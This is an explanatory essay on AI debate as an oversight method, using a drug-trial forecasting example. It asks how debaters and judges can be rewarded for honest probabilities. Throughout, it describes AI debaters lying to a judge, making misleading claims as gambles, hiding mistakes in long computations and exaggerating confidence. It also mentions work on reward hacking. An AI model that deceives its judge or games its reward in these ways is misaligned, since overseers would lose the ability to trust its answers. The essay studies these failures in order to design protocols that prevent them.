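# Debate protocols for questions whose honest answer is a probability

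## What does it mean to debate a question whose honest answer is a probability?

Debate is a proposed method for training and supervising artificial intelligence. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge's decision determines each system's reward. A debate protocol is the set of rules for this game, such as who speaks when, what the judge returns, and how each debater is rewarded. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game, in which the judge picks one debater as the winner and the other loses. That suits a question such as whether a proof contains an error, but for many other questions the most truthful answer anyone can give is a probability, such as "about 70%".

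### The game

The basic game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a person who asks where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The judge has heard nothing about the beaches or about Alaska in summer, but doesn't need to, because a strong debater with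 a better line of argument would have used it. One short exchange is therefore evidence about all the exchanges that never took place. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate the moves in a professional Go game can still count the score at the end.

Debate is meant to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a system that writes a long report on public policy or scientific experiments for people who don't understand the science well enough to check it. Rewarding answers that look good is a poor substitute for checking them. In *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare it to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and wrong answers. In a debate, a second system, as capable as the first,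 has a reason to find flaws in the first system's answer and point them out to the judge.

Irving and colleagues prove a mathematical version of this hope, in which a fast algorithm replaces the human judge and the debaters have unlimited computing power. If both debaters play as well as possible, the debate gives the right answer to any question in the class PSPACE, which is roughly the set of questions a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. They present the result as an analogy and leave open whether human judges are good enough.

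Once training is over, nobody has to hold the debate at all. The user can take the answer from step 2 and stop there.

### Why honesty might win

This scheme doesn't reward honesty directly because nobody can check it directly. Instead, the payoffs are zero-sum. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) formalizes this as u₂ = −u₁, where u₁ is Alice's payoff and u₂ is Bob's. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both behave honestly, but without an independent definition of honesty, the two could agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward.

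Debate is supposed to produce honesty because of the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim is true, then when Alice lies, Bob does best by exposing the lie. Alice then tends to lose and would do better by switching to the truth, so a pair of strategies in which one debater lies doesn't last. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither debater gains by changing theirs alone, and Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium of the game both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Training by self-play, in which a system plays against copies of itself and gets better at winning, would then lead towards honest answers.

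Training might not make debaters reliably honest. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies left to catch, forget how to catch them. A debater that goes back to lying then wins for a while.

Even a stable equilibrium is a fairly weak guarantee, because it only makes honesty the best reply to a particular opponent, whereas a dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which following the rules honestly and correctly is dominant for both debaters. It compares this with an earlier protocol in which Bob has a winning reply to every dishonest strategy of Alice's, but the reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways. Neither guarantee means much without a definition of the honest answer, which takes some care when the question is about chances.

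### Assigned sides and chosen sides

In the 2018 design, debaters choose what to argue for, so nobody has to lie. If both think Bali is the best destination, both may say so. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes a version in which the judge can declare a tie, and predicts that ties will be common between strong debaters because a debater who contradicted a true statement would lose.

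Experimenters have often assigned the sides instead. Irving and colleagues did so in their first test, which used images of handwritten digits. One debater had to name the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that served as judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. It picked the honest side 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. The rationale for assigning sides is that if the honest side beats every liar, a debater free to choose would choose to be honest.

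Barnes and colleagues did the same with people debating physics puzzles. One person defended the correct answer and another defended a clearly worse one. The judge knew from the rules that exactly one of them was trying to make true claims.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a mixed arrangement used at Google DeepMind in 2026. Alice proposes a solution to a mathematics problem, and Bob attacks it whether or not it is right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton liken Bob to a highly motivated defense attorney. Bob may lie, and they accept this because they keep only Alice's first answer after training.

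Assigning an honest side assumes that one side is true. The digits meet that condition by construction. Barnes and colleagues had to find questions that met it, and one of their criteria for a good question was that, to someone who understands the problem, "there is clearly one right answer".

### A question with no honest side

Now suppose a drug company has tested a new drug in two small trials and is starting a large final one. The trial's plan names its main goal in advance, such as fewer heart attacks than in a placebo group. The debate question is whether the trial will meet that goal. Two AI debaters have read all the data from the earlier trials, but the judge hasn't. The data are encouraging but limited, and both debaters put the chance of success at 0.7. If one is assigned to argue "yes" and the other "no", neither is defending what it believes.

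The 0.7 is a credence, the probability that someone assigns to a proposition given what they know. Credences in a proposition and its negation should add up to 1, so a debater at 0.7 for success is committed to 0.3 for failure. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far language models defer to the people they talk to, uses this rule to check its method. An automated scorer rated how much credence a set of responses expressed in a proposition, and then in its negation. The sum of the two ratings differed from 1 by an average of 0.029. This suggests that credences can be read off a text consistently, but it is a weak test of the credences themselves, since 0.99 and 0.01 also add up to 1.

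Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated debater gives claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them turn out true. A single drug trial can't test this, because the drug either meets the goal or doesn't, and a failure wouldn't show that 70% was the wrong probability to give. But if the debater gave 70% to each of a hundred drugs and only 40 succeeded, the debater was almost certainly overconfident.

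It could still have been honest. Honesty is a matter of reporting the credence one has, and calibration a matter of how well such credences track the world, so a debater can sincerely report a bad number. (Proper scoring rules are payments designed to make the sincere report the most profitable one.)

### Where the uncertainty comes from

In the drug case, the probability is less than 1 mainly because the event hasn't happened yet. More thought won't remove this kind of uncertainty. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, even a person with access to all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think would probably still be uncertain about the future. One advantage of such questions is that everyone learns the outcome if the company publishes the result.

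Other uncertainty is about facts that are already fixed. For example, the early trials may have made the drug look better than it was because patients who felt worse dropped out. The records that would show whether this happened may be missing, so the debaters have to judge from the evidence they have, and they may never learn the answer.

A debater may also have every fact it needs but too little time to work out what follows from them. Barnes and colleagues describe debaters who must count how many items in a very long range satisfy some condition. They can count exactly over short stretches, but beyond that they rely on a rule of thumb whose errors average out to zero. The true count is fixed, and enough computing power would determine it with certainty. Without that power, an honest debater can only give an estimate, with some probability on each of the nearby values.

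The 2018 theory left this case out by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, object that the honest debater might then need an exponential number of steps, which soon becomes too many for any real computer as problems get larger. Their protocols let the honest debater succeed with a polynomial number, which grows far more slowly. A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake in a computation too long to finish, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments.

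For questions that are too hard, Irving and colleagues proposed that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. For example, Alice can claim that 100 moves won't settle who wins a game. She and Bob then play it out, with Bob trying to finish quickly and Alice trying to delay, and Alice has shown she was right if the game is still going after 100 moves. But "we can't know" poorly describes the drug debaters' position, because they know a good deal and can convey it by answering 0.7.

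A vague question is different from one whose answer is a probability. A reader who commented on the work of Barnes and colleagues offered "Are viruses alive?" as a question with no single right answer, because it depends on a vague definition. Learning more biology doesn't obviously help. According to an article in The Conversation, some giant viruses have as many genes as bacteria, and their discovery has blurred the line further. Someone who knew everything about viruses could still be unsure whether to call them alive. Giving "viruses are alive" a credence of 0.5 would suggest that there is a hidden fact, equally likely to go either way. No outcome will ever settle the question, so the credence can't be checked for calibration.

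We can tell the cases apart by asking what would settle the question. If a trial result, a lost file or a faster computer would settle it, a probability makes sense. If settling it takes a decision about how to use a word, someone should make the question more precise first. "Would most biologists in a survey call viruses alive?" has an outcome, and so does the question about the drug's stated goal. "Does the drug work?" may not, until someone says how much benefit counts as working. Barnes and colleagues had this problem with several physics puzzles that had seemed promising. While preparing the dishonest side, they found that the question was underspecified and that there was also a reasonable case for a different answer.

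### Whose probability?

A probability depends on information, and the judge and the debaters have different information. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all drugs that reach a final trial succeed. A judge who knows only this will say 0.5 for every drug. The debaters, who have read the data, give 0.7 to six drugs in ten and 0.2 to the other four. If the debaters are perfectly calibrated, the overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, as the judge expected. The judge and the debaters are then both perfectly calibrated but disagree about every drug, so calibration alone isn't enough to identify the honest answer.

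From here on, the honest answer means the debaters' credence given everything they know, which is 0.7 in the drug case. The definition uses their credence because debaters are there to supply what the judge lacks, and the judge could have said 0.5 without any help. For simplicity, both debaters hold the same credence. This is plausible under the 2018 design, in which Irving and colleagues suggest using two copies of one system, because copies that have read the same files should reach similar numbers.

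With this choice, however, a judge can weigh every statement correctly and still miss the honest answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions a coin flip that both debaters can see and the judge can't. The debaters' credence in heads is 1 or 0. The judge has nothing to check, and if the liar argues as well as the honest debater, the judge should stay at 0.5 however long the debate lasts. In the drug trial, the debaters can show the judge some of their evidence, such as a table from an earlier trial, but not everything they learned from reading all of the data. A judge who correctly weighs what they present and ends at 0.6 may still be a tenth away from the honest answer.

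## Why does a win-or-lose debate fit such questions badly?

A judge who ends the drug debate at a probability of 0.6 cannot report that number under the 2018 rules, because the judge can only name a winner. People often fail to distinguish this binary verdict from two other features a debate may have, which are assigned sides and zero-sum payoffs.

Protocols combine these features differently. In the 2018 game, the debaters choose their own answers, but the verdict has two values and the payoffs are zero-sum. The debate prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) has all three features. It assigns each debater one of two opposing statements, tells the debater that a judge will pick the winner, and forbids conceding. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) has only the two-valued verdict. Its debaters argue for their own positions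 and can both win or both lose, but the judge still has to label the proposed answer correct or incorrect. Because a protocol can have some of these features without the others, we can ask which of them causes trouble when the honest answer is 0.7.

### Assigned sides

Suppose Alice has to argue that the trial will meet its goal, and Bob has to argue that it won't. Neither may answer with a probability such as 0.7. If Bob admitted that success was more likely than failure, he would be conceding the debate.

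The usual reason for assigning sides is that the truth helps whoever defends it. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) builds a mathematical model on this idea, in which the true state of affairs determines what each debater can do, and the debater on the right side generally has more and better arguments. That is plausible for a question about a proof, but in the drug debate neither side is right yet. If the trial succeeds next year, Alice will turn out to have been right, but she has the same files and arguments now as she would if it were going to fail. The balance of arguments can at best reflect the 0.7 probability.

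Assigned sides also change what it means for a debate to work. In the discussion under the forum post *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020), abramdemski notes that once the answers are fixed in advance, it no longer makes sense to ask whether telling the truth is an equilibrium. The remaining question is whether the debate exposes false claims, given enough time. But Bob can defend "no" without making any false claims, by listing real weaknesses of the early trials while Alice lists their real strengths.

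A debate like this could still be useful. A judge who hears the best evidence on both sides, as a court does, might well arrive at 0.7. But the user can't skip the debate after training and take a debater's opening answer. A debater trained on assigned sides has learned to argue for whichever side it gets, so its opening answer doesn't show what it believes. The user has to hold a debate every time and rely on the judge's probability, so the protocol must let the judge give one.

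### What a verdict throws away

A judge who must pick a side and wants to be right as often as possible picks the more likely one. The verdict is "yes" whether the probability of "yes" is 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99, so someone who sees only the verdict can't tell these cases apart.

This matters whenever an action is worth taking only at better than even odds. Suppose a manufacturer has to decide before the trial ends whether to build a factory for the drug. If the drug succeeds, the early start earns an extra $10 million. If it fails, the company loses $90 million. If the company's credence in success is p, the expected gain in millions is 10p − 90(1 − p), or 100p − 90, so building makes sense only when p is above 0.9.

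| Credence in success | Verdict | Expected result of building |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | yes | loss of $39 million |
| 0.70 | yes | loss of $20 million |
| 0.99 | yes | gain of $9 million |

If half of the drugs that get a "yes" have a credence of 0.7 and the other half 0.99, a company that builds after every "yes" loses an average of $5.5 million per drug. It would do better to never build, but then it would miss the drugs at 0.99. A company that knew the credences would build only for those drugs and gain an average of $4.5 million per drug.

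The manufacturer could ask a different question, such as "Is the chance of success above 0.9?" Debaters who put the chance at 0.7 can honestly answer "no" to that. But an investor who needs only a chance of 0.6 would have to hold another debate. It would also be hard to check whether the judge answered such questions correctly, since a success is compatible with a chance of 0.7 as well as 0.95.

Verdicts also make poor rewards for training. abramdemski points out that a judge who sides with the more plausible answer ignores any argument that doesn't change which answer it favors. Suppose the judge starts at 0.95, and Bob reveals that many patients dropped out of the early trials, which lowers the judge's probability to 0.7. This argument matters to the manufacturer, because it turns a $5 million expected gain from building into a $20 million expected loss. Bob earns nothing for it, because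 the verdict is still "yes".

Letting the debaters choose their own answers doesn't solve this. If Alice proposes "70%" and the judge has to label it correct or incorrect, it isn't clear what would make that answer correct. The judge could check the answer to a mathematics problem against an answer key, but the trial's outcome is either 1 or 0, and 0.7 matches neither.

### When the closer number wins

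One obvious repair is to have each debater state a probability. After the company publishes the trial result, the debater whose probability is closer to the outcome wins. A coin flip settles ties.

Suppose Alice and Bob both believe that a trial has a 70% chance of success. Alice honestly says 0.7, and Bob says 0.8. If the trial succeeds, the outcome is 1 and Bob wins because he is closer. If it fails, the outcome is 0 and Alice wins. Both therefore expect Bob to win 70% of the time, and he would do equally well by saying 0.71 or 1.

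Alice can do the same to Bob by going above 0.8. In general, if both debaters have a credence p greater than 0.5:

- the debater with the higher number wins with probability p;
- the debater with the lower number wins with probability 1 − p;
- with equal numbers, each wins half the time.

Each debater therefore wants to give the higher number, and 1 is the only number that the other can't exceed. When both say 1, each wins half the time, and a debater who switched to any lower number would win only 30% of the time. Both saying 1 is the game's only equilibrium. By the same reasoning, both debaters say 0 when the credence is 0.3.

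So the user hears "1" at a credence of 0.51 and "1" at 0.99. That is exactly as much information as the verdict gave.

A win-or-lose debate rewards the debater whose probability is closer to the outcome, which encourages exaggeration. Suppose we measure accuracy as 1 minus the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). At a credence of 0.7, a debater who says 0.7 expects an accuracy of 0.79, and one who says 1 expects only 0.70. But saying 1 raises the debater's chance of beating an honest opponent from 50% to 70%.

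Forecasting contests have the same problem. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own scores. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1, which can make well-calibrated people look overconfident. They also found that a reader who adjusts properly for the exaggeration can still be well calibrated. But when only winning counts, every credence above 0.5 leads to the same report, so the adjustment can't recover the differences between them. A reader who learns that drugs rated 1 succeed 80% of the time could say 0.8 for all of them and be calibrated, but still couldn't tell which drugs the forecaster privately put at 0.7 and which at 0.99.

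Forecasters can gain by exaggerating even when they disagree. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) describe two forecasters with credences of 0.8 and 0.9 in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. If both are honest, the one at 0.8 wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports a probability above 0.9, she expects to win 80% of the time.

People do this in real contests. In 2017, Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, ran a contest to predict the results of the US college basketball tournament. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner, Andrew Landgraf, who said he modelled each team's chance of winning each game and then what his competitors were likely to submit. He submitted the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

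Even a forecaster who knows nothing has a reason to sound certain. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) works out the equilibrium for a single event when only one of two forecasters has any information. In the drug trial example, suppose Alice has read the data and knows the chance is 0.7, while Bob hasn't and is at 0.5. In equilibrium, Alice says 1 and Bob says 0 or 1 at random, so Alice wins 60% of the time.

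Win-or-lose contests don't always push forecasters towards the extremes. Monroe and colleagues found that when a contest covers many events and the best total score wins, a forecaster who is far ahead may report less extreme probabilities than she believes. For example, if there are at least 32 events and she has a credence of 0.9 in each, while her uninformed rivals report about 0.5, she does better by reporting 0.7 than anything close to 0.9, because caution protects her lead. They also found that two forecasters will be roughly honest if both have a real chance of winning and each is sufficiently unsure what the other will report.

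A developer might therefore try giving one reward for a whole batch of questions. I doubt this would be enough for debate.

 Two copies of one system that have read the same files have little reason to be unsure about each other's numbers.

### Gambling from behind

Exaggeration helps a forecaster win by making their score more variable. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes this in winner-take-all contests, where forecasters may accept a worse expected score in return for a more variable one. Irving and colleagues expected something similar from the arguments in a debate, and compare it to Go, where a player who is behind may start a large fight. The fight makes the player's expected final score worse but gives them some chance of winning, and the size of a loss doesn't matter.

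Suppose Bob has argued that the drug trial will fail, and the judge puts the probability of success at 0.6. If Bob says nothing more, he loses. He could make a misleading claim about the early data. There is a 20% chance that Alice fails to answer it and the judge's estimate drops to 0.4, and an 80% chance that she exposes it and the estimate rises to 0.7. The average of the judge's final estimate is then 0.64, so the claim hurts Bob's case. But it raises his chance of winning from 0 to 20%, so he makes it.

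To fix this, Irving and colleagues suggest a graded score. The judge gives Alice any score a between −1 and 1, and Bob gets −a. For example, the judge could set a to twice the probability it assigns to success, minus 1. If Bob stays silent, the judge ends at 0.6, so Alice gets 0.2 and Bob gets −0.2. If he makes the misleading claim, his expected score is −0.28, so silence is now better for him.

A graded score removes the reward for gambles that fail on average, but it still rewards lies that work. If Bob's claim had a 50% chance of getting past Alice, the judge would end at 0.55 on average, and Bob would gain from making it. Discouraging gambles also has a drawback, since some are honest. As Irving and colleagues note, a debater who is losing may search for a subtle argument that has some chance of proving important.

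### "Nobody can know"

The 2018 design's other way to deal with uncertainty is to reward justified ignorance. In the vacation debate, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob would have to show an advantage of Bali that no comparable advantage of Alaska offsets.

Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that we can never know anything for certain. This could easily happen in the drug trial example. If Alice says "nobody can know whether the trial will succeed", she is right, and Bob can't refute her by arguing for "yes" or "no". She could say the same about a drug with a 0.99 probability of success, so a judge who required certainty would give the same answer to every question about the future.

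Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but Irving and colleagues point out that unwarranted confidence is harder to see. Alice may give a confident answer when she should admit ignorance, and Bob may be unable to win by pointing this out.

A more sensible judge would ask whether anyone can do better than ignorance. Bob could produce a table from an earlier trial and argue that it should move the judge above 0.5, the success rate for drugs in general. That would refute "nobody can know", but the judge still wouldn't know how far above 0.5 to go. In the discussion under abramdemski's post, Paul Christiano, one of the designers of the 2018 game, similarly suggests treating "I don't know but I suspect X" as a better answer than "definitely X" when there is no time left to argue a point further. In the drug debate, that would favor the more honest answer. But "I suspect"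 could mean 0.6 or 0.85, and the manufacturer or the investor needs to know which.

### Draws and "don't know" verdicts

The judge could also be the one to admit ignorance. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), which covers questions people disagree on, two copies of a model argue opposing stances for three rounds. A third copy then decides whether one stance is better or the debate is a tie. A tie suits a credence near 0.5, but not the drug debate, where the evidence favors one side.

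A "don't know" verdict can cover a wider range. Suppose the judge says "yes" for probabilities above 0.9, "no" for those below 0.1 and "don't know" in between, and the debaters split the reward when the verdict is "don't know". The manufacturer can now act on a "yes". The investor who needs a 60% chance is no better off, because 0.51 and 0.89 both get a "don't know".

This kind of verdict works best when someone could supply a proof. A judge who has to pick a side in a mathematics debate may pick the more persuasive debater, whereas one who can say "don't know" can wait for a proof. The judge prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is even stricter, and tells the judge to count a solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced result without proving it. Nobody can prove that a drug will succeed, so a judge who waited for proof would always say "don't know".

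Splitting the reward also makes it easier to gain by confusing the judge. Suppose the honest probability for a drug is 0.99 and Bob argues for "no". Under an ordinary verdict, he gains nothing unless he brings the judge's probability below 0.5. With a split reward, he earns half the prize if he brings it below 0.9.

Giving neither debater a reward after a "don't know" creates a different problem. If the honest answer is 0.7, Bob gets nothing whether the judge says "don't know" or "yes". If Alice exaggerates and pushes the judge to 0.95, Bob has no reason to correct her unless he thinks he can win outright. Splitting the reward at least gives him a reason to keep the judge at "don't know".

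Draws may also slow down training. abramdemski worries that the system learns nothing from a round in which both debaters give the same answer, and considers awarding draws to the first speaker. Under that rule, the second speaker would do best to tell a plausible lie. In the drug debate, if Alice opened with 0.7, Bob would have to name a different number even though he agreed with her. Vanessa Kosoy replies that a payoff of 0 on a scale from −1 to 1 still gives the system a reason to look for something better, but grants that debaters who agree have less reason to look for flaws in each other's answers.

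### Which feature does the damage

A win-or-lose verdict fails to reward honest probabilities even when the payoffs don't set the debaters against each other. Suppose each debater wins a fixed prize whenever its number is on the same side of 0.5 as the outcome. Both can win, so the game isn't zero-sum. But a debater that believes the probability is 0.7 wins as much by saying 1, so the prize gives it no reason to say 0.7.

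Changing the verdict helps even if the payoffs stay zero-sum. The zero-sum graded score from −1 to 1 removes Bob's reason to gamble. Zero-sum payoffs can even make the honest probability each debater's best report, as Witkowski and colleagues show with a lottery in which a more accurate forecast gives a better chance of winning the prize.

They also prove that no fixed rule for picking a winner can always make the honest report strictly better than every other report, which is why they need the lottery. A forecaster can choose among infinitely many numbers, but a fixed rule can produce only finitely many patterns of wins and losses, so some different numbers must get the same result, as 0.71 and 1 did against Alice's 0.7.

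Most of the damage comes from a fixed rule that turns a matter of degree into a win or a loss. Assigning sides does less harm because the judge can still reach a probability such as 0.7 after hearing both, even though neither debater can argue for it.

Replacing the verdict with a graded score makes the judge's task harder. Irving and colleagues say it is unclear how to ask people for such scores. They suggest that noisy verdicts could sometimes be used instead. If a judge that puts the probability at 0.7 says "yes" 70% of the time, the average over many verdicts will approach 0.7. Either way, the judge needs a reason to report 0.7 when that is what it believes.

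## How can a judge be rewarded for stating an honest probability?

Suppose the judge ends the drug debate at a credence of 0.7, and the developer pays it $1 for every correct verdict. The judge does best by always saying "yes", which is right 70% of the time. If it said "yes" only 70% of the time, so that its average verdict revealed its credence, it would be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Paying for correct verdicts therefore discourages the noisy verdicts that Irving and colleagues suggested. The developer has to ask for a probability and set the payment so that the judge expects to earn the most by stating its actual credence.

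### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a payment. Let p be the judge's credence, q the probability it states, and x the outcome, which is 1 if the drug succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the payment is S(q, x), the judge expects to earn

p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0).

The rule is proper if no other report has a higher expected payment than q = p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The difference matters because a rule can be proper without rewarding honesty. A flat fee is proper, for example, since the judge earns the same whatever it reports. Paying for correct verdicts is also proper but not strictly proper, since a judge who believes the probability is 0.7 can expect to earn as much by reporting 1 as by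 reporting 0.7. From here on, "proper" means strictly proper.

An AI judge's reward is a number that it is trained to maximize on average. Human judges can receive money, and one study of human debates paid its judges according to a logarithmic score.

The two best-known proper rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score:

- The Brier loss is (q − x)², the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, so a developer could pay 1 minus the loss.
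- The log score is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

Gneiting and Raftery's version of the Brier score counts the errors on "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles the loss. Neither doubling the loss nor adding a fixed amount to every payment changes the judge's best report. Gneiting and Raftery date the Brier score to 1950 and the log score to 1952 or earlier. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in the 1970s turned proper scoring rules into a systematic way of assessing forecasts, with uses in weather forecasting, economics and psychology.

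We can prove in two lines that honesty is best under the Brier score. The judge's expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Under a squared-error penalty, the judge's expected loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is its credence and q is the probability it reports. The judge can't change the first term, which depends only on its credence. The second term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the lowest expected loss. If the judge's credence is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 adds 0.04 and raises it to 0.25.

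If a judge with credence p reports q, its expected log score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). This rises as q increases to p and then falls, so it is highest when the judge reports its credence. At a credence of 0.7, the expected score is −0.611 for a report of 0.7 and −0.765 for a report of 0.9.

### Payments that look fair but aren't proper

A simpler rule, rewarding the judge with the probability it placed on the true answer, would encourage it to exaggerate its confidence. A judge that says 0.7 would get 0.7 if the drug succeeds and 0.3 if it fails. If the judge believes the drug has a 0.7 chance of success and reports a probability of q, its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest when q is 1, so the judge does best by claiming to be certain that the drug will succeed.

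| Stated probability | Expected Brier loss | Expected log score | Expected probability on the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.210 | −0.611 | 0.580 |
| 0.90 | 0.250 | −0.765 | 0.660 |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | −1.389 | 0.696 |
| 1.00 | 0.300 | −∞ | 0.700 |

Gneiting and Raftery show that the same payment also fails for forecasts of continuous quantities, such as temperatures, because it encourages forecasters to put too much probability on the values they think most likely.

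A developer can also make a proper rule improper by adjusting it for the difficulty of each question. Suppose only 20% of drugs for some disease succeed, and the developer divides the judge's Brier loss by the loss of someone who always says 0.2. That divisor is 0.64 when a drug succeeds and 0.04 when it fails, so the judge's errors count 16 times as much after a failure. A judge with a credence of 0.7 would then do best to report about 0.13. Weather forecasters use adjustments of this kind, known as skill scores, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally improper. The problem fades if the developer instead divides the judge's average loss over many independent forecasts by the average loss from always saying 0.2, since one outcome then hardly affects the divisor.

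### Choosing between the two rules

The Brier and log scores penalize confident mistakes very differently. If the judge gives a probability of 0.9 that the drug works and it fails, the Brier loss is 0.81. The loss rises to 0.98 at 0.99 but only to 0.998 at 0.999, because it can never exceed 1. Under the log score, the losses for the same three mistakes are 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9. Each additional nine adds another 2.3, and a judge that says 1 and is wrong has an infinite loss.

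The log score therefore gives a judge more reason to be careful near 0 and 1. For example, a judge with a credence of 0.99 that reports 0.999 adds only 0.00008 to its expected Brier loss, but 0.014 to its expected log loss. But under the log score, a single confident mistake can outweigh everything else the judge has done. A developer can avoid infinite losses by accepting only reports between 0.01 and 0.99, but then it can't distinguish a credence of 0.99 from one of 0.9999.

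Another way to choose a scoring rule is to ask who will use the probability. The manufacturer's threshold for acting is 0.9, and the investor's is 0.6. A user with a threshold of t loses t/(1 − t) times as much by acting on a drug that fails as by missing one that succeeds. The manufacturer, for example, would lose $90 million on a failure and gain $10 million on a success. Gneiting and Raftery present a theorem by Schervish that, under mild conditions, a proper scoring rule adds up the losses from such mistakes across users with different thresholds. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. The log score gives more weight to extreme thresholds, with about 25 times as much on 0.99 as on 0.5. Paying for correct verdicts puts all the weight on a threshold of 0.5.

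### A sincere judge can still be wrong

Under a proper scoring rule, the judge maximizes its expected reward by reporting its credence, whatever that credence is. If Bob misleads the judge and its credence falls from 0.7 to 0.4, reporting 0.4 now gives it the highest expected reward.

The rule does give the judge a reason to become better informed. In the earlier example, the judge knew only that half of all drugs succeed, while the debaters gave six in ten drugs a 0.7 chance of success and the other four a 0.2 chance. If the judge says 0.5 every time, its average Brier loss is 0.25. If it learned the debaters' credences and reported them, its average loss would be 0.6 × 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.19. The judge can achieve that improvement only if the debate conveys what the debaters know.

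A single outcome can't show that 0.7 was the right probability. Suppose two judges report 0.7 and 0.9 for drugs that each have a 70% chance of success. On any one drug, the judge that reports 0.9 gets the better Brier score 70% of the time. Over ten drugs, it has the better total score 15% of the time and ties 23% of the time. Over a hundred, it has the better total only about 1% of the time. Reporting 0.7 is still the best choice for a single drug, because the judge has to report before it knows the outcome, but only if it aims to maximize its expected score rather than to beat the other judge.

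An honest judge can also make the debaters harder to train. abramdemski considers a debate in which one debater answers first and usually picks the best answer. An honest judge that knows this will favor the first speaker from the start, and may accept weak arguments from it. Vanessa Kosoy, who thinks the judge should state its honest opinion, would instead assign one debater to "yes" and the other to "no", so that speaking first is not evidence of being right.

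### Questions with no known outcome

All of this requires a known outcome. The drug trial will have one, but we may never find out why patients left the early trials. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives other examples, such as the effect of a policy or economic conditions in the distant future.

The simplest remedy is to score the judge only on questions whose answers will become known. If the developer picks one question in twenty at random and finds out the answer, the judge receives less total reward but should still be honest about all twenty, as long as it can't tell which ones will be picked. In practice it often could, because questions with known answers tend to be about the near future or things that are easy to look up. A judge trained on them could learn to be honest only about questions of that kind. Even a judge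 that is always sincere may be well calibrated on next year's trials and badly calibrated on the effects of a policy over fifty years.

Whether a question gets scored may also depend on its answer. Suppose companies publish every successful trial but only half of the failures, and the developer scores only published trials. Out of a hundred drugs with a 70% chance of success, the developer would score about 70 successes and 15 failures. The judge would then get the best average score by reporting 70/85, or about 0.82, rather than 0.7.

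### Scoring against a better-informed judge

A developer could score the first judge against a second judge who knows more, instead of waiting for an outcome. If the first judge reports a probability of q and the second judge's final probability is r, the first judge's log score is r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q). The first judge then maximizes its expected score by reporting the average value it expects r to take.

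This can lead to honesty. Suppose the first judge's credence is 0.7, and the second judge will know everything the first knows and also see some interim results. The first judge thinks there is a 60% chance that these results will move the second judge to 0.9 and a 40% chance that they will move it to 0.4, so the second judge's expected credence is 0.7. Srinivasan and colleagues show that, in general, if the first judge reports truthfully and the second believes it, the first expects the second's final credence to equal its own on average.

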